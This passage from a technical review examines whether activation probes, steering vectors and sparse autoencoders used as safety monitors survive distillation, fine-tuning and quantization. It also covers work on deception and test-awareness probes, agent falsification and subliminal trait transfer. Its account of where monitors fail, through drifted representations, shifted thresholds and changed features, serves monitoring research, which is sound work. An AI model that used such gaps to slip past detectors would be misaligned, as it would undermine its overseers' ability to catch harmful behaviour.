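The earlier formula for round clouds predicts that a frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the student's class separation. To test this, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation, then divided the frozen probe's separation by that of a new probe trained on the student. The frozen probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more of the separation than the formula predicts.

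One likely reason is that a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the safety direction, because logistic regression also accounts for how the activations spread. Part of the rotation may therefore have been at right angles to the weights, where it doesn't affect the scores.

The calculation may also overstate how much the frozen probes kept. Each new probe had thousands of weights but at most 400 training prompts, so it probably fell short of the best possible probe for that student, which would make the share kept look larger. In three of the four families, the uncertainty in that share is larger than its gap from the prediction, and Tsatsos describes the pattern as exploratory.

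Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety to test whether the rotation of 30° to 35° meant that distillation had specifically disturbed the model's representation of harm. The eight XSTest groups can be divided into two sets of four in 35 ways, and each division gives a direction from the mean of one set to the mean of the other. The other three labels came from surface features of the prompts: an opening "How", a capitalised word anywhere but at the start, and above-median length.

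The control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. In three families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-based directions, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B slightly less than all of them. The margins were about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

Distillation therefore seems to have rotated many directions, including the safety direction, by about this much. However, the 35 group-based controls are weaker evidence than 35 independent controls would be, because they all combine the same eight group averages. They also measure only how far the directions rotated, not whether probes for the other labels would have kept working.

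### How much the prompt's words give away

A probe that only detects alarming words adds little to a simple text filter. Tsatsos therefore trained several classifiers on the prompt text alone and tested them on the same prompts as the probes. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

On OR-Bench, the text classifier's AUC was 0.640 and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The lead was smallest for the Llama probe on its base model. It grew to about 0.07 on the Llama student, which is still modest for a tool that needs access to the model's internals.

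Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had already found that such probes can depend heavily on wording. They trained probes in the usual way, on harmful requests from one benchmark and harmless instructions from another. The probes were nearly always more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. But a classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% on the same task, so the probes' high accuracy was weak evidence that they had detected harmfulness.

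Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same phrasing. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged 79% of the harmless versions of one benchmark's requests, but only 4% after the researchers rephrased them. The probe had apparently learned the benchmark's wording. The study's probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

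When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% correctly on every dataset. The weakness was therefore in what the probes had learned to detect, and better training prompts may help. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where both harmful and harmless prompts contain alarming words, and these probes beat the text classifiers. Their lead was smaller on OR-Bench, which suggests that this training only partly solved the problem.

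Wang and colleagues tested probes on new datasets and found that they performed similarly poorly on base and instruction-tuned models. A probe moved from a starting checkpoint to a student will therefore probably keep its weaknesses. A small change in AUC shows that the probe works about as well as it did before the move, but it may still not work well enough.

### A steady AUC with more false alarms

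AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a filter also needs a threshold. The default threshold for logistic regression is a score of zero, where the estimated probability of "unsafe" is 50%. The table shows what the probes flagged on their own base models, before any transfer. The last column instead uses a threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

| Base model | Toxic prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged | Toxic prompts flagged at the XSTest threshold |
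|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 34% |

At the default threshold, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the alarming but harmless prompts on the students and 29% to 42% on the base models. Their AUC for separating these prompts from the toxic ones changed by at most 0.042.

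The simplest explanation is a uniform shift in the scores, which leaves the AUC unchanged. If distillation moves every activation by the same vector v, every score changes by w·v. When w·v is positive, more of both the harmful and harmless prompts score above the threshold.

The Llama probe shows how large the effect can be. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. Since it flags 35% of the harmless prompts and 59% of the toxic ones, the class means must lie 0.39 spreads below the threshold and 0.23 above it. The separation is then about 0.61, which gives an AUC of 0.67, the same as the measured value. Now raise every score by half a spread:

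| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming but harmless prompts flagged | 35% | 55% |
| Toxic prompts flagged | 59% | 77% |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The shifted probe ranks prompts exactly as well as before, but the team is now using it at a trade-off nobody chose, where it catches more toxic prompts and raises more false alarms.

Resetting the threshold using the student's own scores corrects for the shift in scores but can't improve how well the probe separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. On the Llama student, the frozen probe's OR-Bench AUC was about 0.71. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 10% of the alarming but harmless prompts would catch only about 31% of the toxic ones.

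The XSTest threshold failed because OR-Bench's toxic prompts received lower scores than XSTest's unsafe prompts, which has nothing to do with distillation. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Overfitting may explain part of this gap, since the probes had trained on those same XSTest prompts and a classifier with thousands of weights often gives its training examples more extreme scores than new ones. A team should therefore set its threshold on prompts that the probe didn't train on.

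A threshold problem may also explain some of the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues report on new datasets. One of their Llama probes reached 99.5% accuracy on familiar data but only 29.0% on HarmBench. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so 29.0% is the share that the probe caught at one threshold. The probe could still have ranked most of the requests it missed above harmless prompts. Something similar happened with the probes that Tsatsos trained, which missed most toxic prompts at the XSTest threshold but separated toxic prompts from ordinary instructions almost perfectly.

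A probe with a very high AUC can still miss many cases when its threshold allows few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsification with an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of falsification cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Those tests didn't involve a distilled model, but a team choosing a threshold for a student would face the same difficulty.

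### Less consistent layer scans

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, had more trouble with probes on some of the same students. Their method adds feed-forward blocks, trained on safety data, to three of a model's layers to make it safer. They chose the layers by training a new linear probe at each one and picking the three whose probes had the lowest loss on validation prompts.

Scans of the DeepSeek students gave less consistent results than scans of instruction-tuned models, so Sun and colleagues used the layers they had found in each student's instruction-tuned counterpart. They suggest that distillation smooths out or moves the differences between layers, but they didn't test this explanation, and they describe the inconsistency only qualitatively.

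The two studies asked different questions and used different methods:

| | Tsatsos | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a base model's probe still work on the student? | Which layers best separate harmful from harmless prompts? |
| Probe used on the student | Frozen, with a new one for comparison | New |
| Prompts | 450 from XSTest, with alarming words in both classes | 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless |
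| Held-out prompts | Whole groups | A random 20% |
| Activation | Mean of the last eight tokens | Last token |
| Measure | AUC | Validation loss |
| Student compared with | Its starting checkpoint | An instruction-tuned model |

Both results can be right. If many layers separate the classes almost equally well, small differences can change which three rank highest while most layers remain usable. Even in the base models that Tsatsos tested, the best layer varied with the training groups, from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. But when Tsatsos transferred the simple safety-direction classifier from each base model to its successors, the largest loss of AUC at any layer was 0.030.

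The choice of measure may matter too. Validation loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, whereas AUC does not measure how confident a probe is. A random split also puts similarly worded prompts in both the training and validation sets, so a layer can score well because it represents wording.

The choice of comparison models may explain some of the difference. Sun and colleagues call the instruction-tuned models the students' originals, but DeepSeek trained these three students from base models, which have no instruction tuning. In the Tsatsos experiments, new probes on the instruction-tuned models beat new probes on the students in three of the four families on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the largest gap was in the Qwen2.5-14B family, where the instruction-tuned model's probe scored 0.815 and the student's scored 0.724. But new probes worked at least about as well on the students as on the base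 models, so the gap may exist because instruction tuning made harmfulness easier for probes to detect, rather than because distillation made it harder.

The method still worked with the borrowed layers, raising DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average safety rate across four benchmarks from 61% to 87%. Sun and colleagues didn't report results for layers chosen from the student itself, so it's unclear whether borrowing layers was better or worse.

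### Deception, test awareness and unsafe answers

Several groups have trained probes for other safety-relevant conditions on DeepSeek students. Each group fitted its probes to the model it tested, so the results show that probes can read a signal in the student, but not that a probe fitted to an earlier model would detect it.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and trained probes to tell the two apart. Accuracy was about 90% on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student, compared with about 80% on Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. It was below 70% on the smallest models, including the DeepSeek student with 1.5 billion parameters. Deception here means defending a wrong answer when instructed to, which may look quite different inside a model from deceiving a user unprompted.

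The same study counted how many separate directions carried the signal. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found nearly 100 such directions in the seven-billion-parameter student. If a student represents harmful requests with similar redundancy, a frozen probe might keep working even after some of the directions it uses have moved, but nobody has tested this.

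*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) trained probes to recognise reasoning in which a model suspects that the user is testing it. The probes were 92.7% accurate on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, compared with 95.4% and 95.1% on two other reasoning models of the same size. The distilled model's probe had only 215 training examples per class, compared with 495 and 376 for the others, which may account for the difference. The probes read activations from the passages that mention a test, so a classifier given only the text of those passages might also do well.

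Predicting whether a model will give an unsafe answer is harder. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) compares probes trained on activations from a model's written reasoning with classifiers that read the reasoning text. The table shows two measures of how well each identified safe answers. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold, and PR-AUC summarises them across all thresholds.

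| Model | F1: probe, best text classifier | PR-AUC: probe, best text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3, 44.0 | 52.7, 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0, 52.4 | 54.2, 61.1 |
| s1.1-7B | 69.1, 52.1 | 73.3, 58.7 |

On both DeepSeek students, the probe was better at the chosen threshold but had no advantage when measured across all thresholds. On s1.1-7B, it was clearly better on both measures. That model is also a distilled student, but its developers fine-tuned it on only 1,000 samples written by R1, while DeepSeek used about 800,000. Heavier distillation may make it harder to predict an unsafe answer from the activations, but the models differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

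### Beyond DeepSeek's students

All four students in the Tsatsos experiments were trained with the same DeepSeek recipe, starting from Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 models. The results may not hold for students trained on a teacher's probabilities, or for students pruned by removing whole layers. They also don't cover heavy reinforcement learning. Tsatsos tested checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, but these had barely changed from their base models, and the probe's AUC moved by at most 0.002.

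The probes also came from each student's starting checkpoint, not from DeepSeek-R1. Probes probably need that shared starting point to transfer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports an average AUC of 0.497, no better than guessing, for safety probes moved unchanged between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have the same width and number of layers but were trained separately.

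Even for our team's student, the test conditions differed from ordinary use. Tsatsos gave the models raw prompts, without the markers that a chat system puts around a user's message, and probed only the prompt's last tokens. A deployed student receives those markers and then writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Where a probe is applied in that text can matter a great deal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that in poorly aligned reasoning models, a refusal probe's score stays high through most of the reasoning on a harmful request and drops sharply just before the answer.

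## Detectors after fine-tuning and quantization, and their repair

DeepSeek made our team's student by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on text written by another model, so tests of frozen probes after other kinds of fine-tuning are relevant. Frozen probes look much worse in the largest such test, by Duan, than in Tsatsos's results on the DeepSeek students. Duan trained only small add-ons to two models, yet AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 45% of the frozen-probe tests on them.

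### Twelve updates to two models

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. A matrix W becomes W + BC, where B and C are thin matrices that share a short inner dimension called the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, as in Duan's experiments, B and C together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. After training, the developer can keep the addition separate or merge it into W.

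Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. A 4-bit format has only 16 levels, and the basic method rounds each weight to the nearest one. QLoRA fine-tunes a quantized model by training a LoRA add-on.

Duan applied twelve updates to two chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five were quantization methods, three of them available only for Qwen. Three were LoRA add-ons, one trained on general instructions, one on safety and refusals, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged those add-ons into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA version of the safety add-on.

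The probes covered four conditions:

- Harmfulness probes separated harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset.
- Privacy probes detected personal information in text.
- High-stakes probes separated artificial prompts about the same topics with high and low stakes.
- Refusal-compliance probes separated the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones.

Each probe read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, which was in the model's chat format. Duan trained probes at six layers from 4 to 24, using five different samples of the training prompts at each layer. A "cell" is one combination of model, condition, update, layer and sample. There were 2,520 cells after Duan left out 360 for which no quantized Gemma model was available.

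| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other methods that quantize only weights | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
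| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of all 840 quantization cells, 1.9% had a drop of at least 0.05. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantization cells had a drop that large, compared with more than 35% of cells in each fine-tuning group. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning can freely move the model's activations.

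The number of cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. Merging an add-on hardly changed the results, and the same cells failed with and without merging, so the two LoRA rows are almost one experiment counted twice. The fine-tuning results come mainly from four add-ons on each of two models. The higher rate for QLoRA is hard to interpret because that row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data.

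### Privacy probes failed most often

The risk depended heavily on what the probe detected.

| Probe | Median AUC before the update | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 31% | −11.7 points |
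| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% | −3.3 points |

Duan reports the rates over all updates, which include many harmless quantization cells. The fine-tuning rates can be calculated from the published counts. Quantization caused 16 big drops, none of them in high-stakes probes, but the counts don't show how many of the 16 were in each of the other three kinds of probe.

Part of the difference comes from using AUC. If scores are normally distributed, a probe that starts at 0.993 must lose about 35% of its class separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, while a probe that starts at 0.848 must lose only 19%. But privacy still shows the larger loss when the median changes are converted to separations, at about 31% compared with 8% for refusal-compliance.

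Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which the model may represent along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. The privacy add-on also trained the models on this kind of text, but that can't fully explain the privacy probes' decline, since they lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each of the three updates in Duan's repair experiment. Refusal-compliance probes stayed fairly stable even when the safety add-on retrained the model's refusals, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break a probe for a related condition.

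### Drift, with some possible erasure

Duan's check for erasure covered 42 cells, and the median new probe recovered 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen probe had lost. For example, if a frozen probe's AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a new probe would typically reach 0.948. In most of these cells, therefore, the signal had drifted but had not been erased.

Drift may not explain every case. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a different kind of probe during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe retrained at the last checkpoint reached only 0.792, recovering about half the loss. Training could have erased some of the information, or the model may have started to encode it in a way that a linear probe detects less well.

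In 12 cells where Duan compared them, AUC also fell more for probes that read the model's response (by 0.082) than for probes that read the prompt (by 0.030). This matters for our team because our student model writes a long chain of reasoning, and the Tsatsos tests covered only prompts.

### How realignment works

When a signal has drifted, the team can try realignment, the repair introduced earlier. The team runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that brings Ax′ as close as possible to x on average, where x is the old model's activation on a prompt and x′ is the new model's. The original probe then scores Ax′. In the earlier example of a student that swapped two coordinates, A would swap them back, given enough prompts. The prompts need no labels because A depends only on how the activations moved. The same A also serves every probe at that layer. But the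 team must have the old model or its stored activations.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using different prompts to fit the maps. The frozen probe had degraded enough to need repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired them all. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951.

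These AUCs are better evidence than the perfect count of successful repairs. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. A probe whose AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet the second condition, taken literally, without any repair.

Two controls showed that the pairing of activations mattered. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other fitted the map on shuffled pairs, which matched each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse.

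### Realigned probes still need a new threshold

Duan judged repairs by AUC, but a deployed filter also uses a threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then froze both the probe and the threshold. They ran 18 tests on 16 publicly released updates, two of which they tested on two datasets. The updates included base models turned into chat models and new versions of existing chat models.

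AUC changed by at most 0.006, so by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes would count as damaged. Yet the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.0% to 15.1% between Mistral-7B and its chat version. When the developer updated that chat model, the probe's false alarms fell, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74% to 37%.

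A uniform shift in scores, the simplest explanation for the extra false alarms on the DeepSeek students, only partly explains how these updates change the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim examined several layers for nine of the updates. In 73% of cases, the shift in the average score on harmless inputs was enough to predict the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5. Including the change in the scores' spread raised that to 90%.

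Realignment often didn't fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on the 18 tests and on nine LoRA runs of their own. A general linear map left the false-alarm rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases, and a map restricted to rotations and reflections left it that far off in 13. Both maps match activations well on average, but a 1% threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

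Resetting the threshold was simpler and worked better. In nine tests, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose the threshold that would flag 1% of them. The false-alarm rate on other prompts was then within 2% of its target on average. But the reset can't restore lost detection. After the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

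Realignment doesn't always restore the ranking either. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous conference submission that tracked probes through the training stages of two other models. Realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a new one, but it sometimes fell short and sometimes did worse than the unadjusted frozen probe.

### Predicting which probes will fail

A team with many probes may want to know which to retest first. Duan trained statistical models to predict the change in a probe's AUC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model, including the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC and how far apart the two classes were in the old activations.

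Duan compared the predictions with simple averages, such as the average drop for the same update and layer. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. In each row, the predictor had no training data from the group it was tested on.

| Left out of training | Best simple average | Best trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
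| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One kind of probe | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One of the two models | 0.643 | 0.669 |

If a team could retest only 30% of its probes, the trained predictor would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the rankings Duan compared it with. Its advantage was smallest on an unseen model, where it had only one other model to learn from. No update in the study was a distillation, so our team has little reason to trust the predictor's forecast for its student. With one probe and a set of labelled prompts, the team can test the probe on the student directly.

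### Why small add-ons did more damage than distillation

DeepSeek trained its students on about 800,000 samples, far more than a typical LoRA run uses. But when Tsatsos transferred XSTest probes to those students, the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010, while the median drop Duan found under LoRA was nearly 0.04.

On XSTest alone, the two studies don't clearly conflict. Duan's XSTest probes were the most stable of the four kinds, with big drops in 8% to 12% of fine-tuning cells. If each of the four DeepSeek students had a 12% chance of a big drop, the chance of seeing none would still be 60%. The Tsatsos result may therefore be weak evidence about privacy probes or probes trained on other harmful prompts.

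The choice of dataset can't be the full explanation, however, because XSTest probes can degrade. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also used XSTest, on two Qwen2.5 models. According to Shire and Kim, standard probes in that study lost 0.05 to 0.10 of AUC, averaged over layers, after LoRA training on only 256 or 512 refusal examples.

The amount of training is also a poor guide to the damage. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA for 25, 100 and 400 steps on each of three datasets. On all three, the false-alarm rate was furthest from its target after 25 steps. The content of the data mattered more. The two safety datasets caused errors five to seven times as large as the general instruction dataset did. Shire and Kim ran each combination only once, but the pattern fits the DeepSeek students, whose training data was mostly reasoning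 traces, not refusals.

The studies also read activations in different ways.

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim, public updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | Chat | Base | Base or chat |
| Prompt format | Chat | Raw text | Raw text or chat |
| Tokens read | Last one | Average of the last eight | Average of the whole prompt |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the base model | Best layer on the old model |
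| Change in AUC | Median of −0.04 under LoRA | −0.011 to +0.010 on students | At most 0.006 either way |

Token position looks like an important difference. In a chat format, the last token usually belongs to the marker that opens the model's reply, where the model is about to choose its first word. Fine-tuning on replies changes that choice directly, so it could easily move the activations there, while averaging over several prompt tokens would dilute the effect. One result from Shire and Kim supports this. When developers fine-tuned the base model OLMo-2 on instructions, a probe on the average of the prompt's tokens gained 0.003 AUC, but a probe on the last token lost 0.048. Shire and Kim also re-selected the layer and probe settings for the last-token test, so position may not explain all of the difference.

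The choice of layer probably explains less. Shire and Kim's frozen probes lost up to 0.106 away from the chosen layer, but in eight of ten cases no layer lost as much as 0.05. The largest loss in the Tsatsos layer scan was 0.030, although that scan used a simpler classifier. Duan's LoRA updates damaged probes at most depths.

Starting from a chat model doesn't seem to be the cause either, because most of Shire and Kim's later updates started from one and their AUCs barely changed. The evidence points most strongly to what the probe detects, which token it reads and what the fine-tuning teaches, but no study has varied these one at a time.

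An experiment to settle this could use DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student, because its starting checkpoint was already a chat model and researchers could test both prompt formats on it. They would train all four of Duan's probe types on that checkpoint, once on the last token and once on an average of the last eight, and apply them unchanged to the student. They would then repeat the test on LoRA versions of the same checkpoint, some trained on refusals and others on reasoning traces.

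If only the last-token probes failed on the student, token position would explain most of the disagreement. If the privacy probes failed at every token position, Tsatsos had probably tested an unusually robust kind of probe. If every probe survived distillation but failed after LoRA training on refusals, the training data would be the most likely cause. Our team could run a small version of this experiment now by training a privacy probe on Llama-3.1-8B and testing it on the student.

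### Reading refused answers after instruction tuning

Some detectors predict a number instead of a yes or no. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes to predict how a base model would answer questions that its chat version usually refuses, such as what a country's average IQ is. The probes only have to predict the model's answer, whether or not it is true. Their input was the activation at the end of a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person.

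They then applied the probes unchanged to the chat versions of two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B. They used prompts designed to get around refusals to see what the chat models would have answered. For many questions about countries and occupations, the base model's probe predicted these answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model did. It often did much worse for political figures and invented names, though in many of those cases the chat model's own probe also did poorly.

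Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by correlation, which stays the same if every prediction shifts or scales by a constant. A high correlation, like a steady AUC, therefore doesn't show that a threshold set on the base model still works.

### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data than training a probe, so reusing one saves more. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on base models and used them to reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. On Mistral-7B, the chat model kept 98.85% of its predictive performance when it ran on the base autoencoder's reconstructions, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model. This scale makes scores look high, because 0% is the model's performance when the activations are replaced with zeros,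 which ruins its predictions.

Those results excluded activation vectors with extreme lengths, such as the one at the start of a text. These made up fewer than 1% of activations, and the base dictionary reconstructed them badly. Further training the base dictionary on 5 million tokens fixed this, whereas training a new dictionary took 800 million. Transfer failed completely on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights.

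Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the test on six pairs of newer models. Moving from ordinary text to chat conversations raised the variance the dictionaries left unexplained by about 5%, but moving from the base to the chat model added only 2% to 3%.

A dictionary can reconstruct a new model's activations well even when its individual features respond to different inputs than before. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the two models shared only 10% to 50% of their active features, but the reconstructions still captured much of what had changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that activations stay closely aligned after fine-tuning while the base dictionary's features diverge much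 more.

This is a problem for a detector built on one or a few features. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and only five appeared on both lists. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, since they read the chat model at the end of its chat markers and the base model at a line break. They didn't test whether the base model's 64 features would still work as a detector on the chat model. Our team could reasonably try a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary on that model's student, but we should use labelled prompts to check what each feature we rely on detects in the student.

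Dictionaries also held up fairly well after pruning. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, choosing weights that were small or that multiplied weak inputs. In the residual stream at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma model, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance, compared with 88.3% for a new dictionary. The gap was wider for the outputs of the attention heads (80.2% against 85.9%). Gupte and colleagues left quantized models for future work. They also didn't retrain the pruned models, which developers do when they combine pruning with distillation.

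## Steering vectors and refusal directions in distilled models

An accurate probe shows that a direction carries information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does by changing activations along the direction and checking how the model's behaviour changes. The two tests can disagree. The backtracking direction of Ward and colleagues steered our team's student but detected backtracking poorly.

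### Computing and applying a steering vector

A difference-of-means vector comes from two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. For a vector that produces pirate speech, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used 100 pairs of prompts, adding a request for pirate speech to one prompt in each pair. They recorded the activation at the marker that opens the model's reply and subtracted the mean of the plain prompts from the mean of the pirate prompts. To steer the model, they added a multiple of this vector v to its activations at one layer:

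h → h + αv

Suppose the pirate prompts have a mean activation of (4, 3) and the plain prompts (1, −1), so v = (3, 4). Adding v with a strength α of 0.5 changes an activation of (2, 1) to (3.5, 3). If the vector captures the trait, the model should start to talk like a pirate without being asked.

The reverse test removes the direction from a model that already has the trait. Blank and colleagues replaced the activation's component along v with the component from an untrained copy, because setting it to zero could push the model into a state it never normally enters. For example, if the unit vector along v is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v. If the untrained copy's component is 0.5, the edited activation is (1.1, −0.2).

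Both tests depend on the layer and the strength of the steering. When Blank and colleagues steered too strongly towards an animal, the model named it even when asked for its least favourite animal. They therefore added such questions and counted only settings where the animal came up in fewer than 10% of the answers to them.

### Traits passed on through number sequences

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Blank and colleagues told a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to cats, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining samples, without the cat prompt. The original model named cats as its favourite animal in 2.0% of answers, and the student did so in 67.7%.

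To explain this, they computed two vectors. The teacher vector is the average change in the original model's activations when the cat prompt replaces a neutral one. The student vector is the average difference in activations between the original model and the fine-tuned student when both get the neutral prompt. They measured activation similarity as the cosine between the two vectors. It rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

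The vectors also affected behaviour. Adding the student vector to the original model made it name cats more often, and undoing the student's change along that vector removed over half the effect. When the researchers removed the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the new student acquired almost none of the preference.

Blank and colleagues then replaced the prompt with a steering vector, so they knew exactly what the student could learn. Some vectors represented styles such as pirate speech, and others were random. With LoRA, every student's similarity to its teacher's vector passed 0.5 within 1,000 training steps. Under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, similarity exceeded 0.3 for every trait tested.

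Random directions would have a cosine close to zero, so these similarities are large. Even so, at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the student vector's squared length lies along the teacher's vector, and at 0.3 only 9% does.

Students learned even the random vectors, which have no meaning that could show up in their answers. A student can therefore inherit a direction from its teacher without any visible change in behaviour. For the animal prompts, students tended to pick up the trait only when steering with the teacher vector could produce it. For four of the 16 animals, steering the original model with the vector never produced the preference, and no student learned to prefer any of those animals.

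### Why shared starting weights matter

The cat preference did not pass to models with different weights. The table shows how often each student named cats before and after training on the numbers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the teacher's own starting point | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 17.7% | 18.2% |
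| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 1.7% |

According to Blank and colleagues, a steering vector has some effects that follow from its meaning and others that are specific to one model. A cat vector makes the model mention cats, but it also makes certain digits slightly more likely. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the change in digits. A copy of the same model can predict those digits better by shifting its activations in the same direction. In a model with other weights, that direction has no particular connection to those digits, so training doesn't favour it.

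They checked this by adding the teacher vector to the original model and measuring its loss on the teacher's numbers. The average loss per token fell from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the improvement from the cat prompt itself. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

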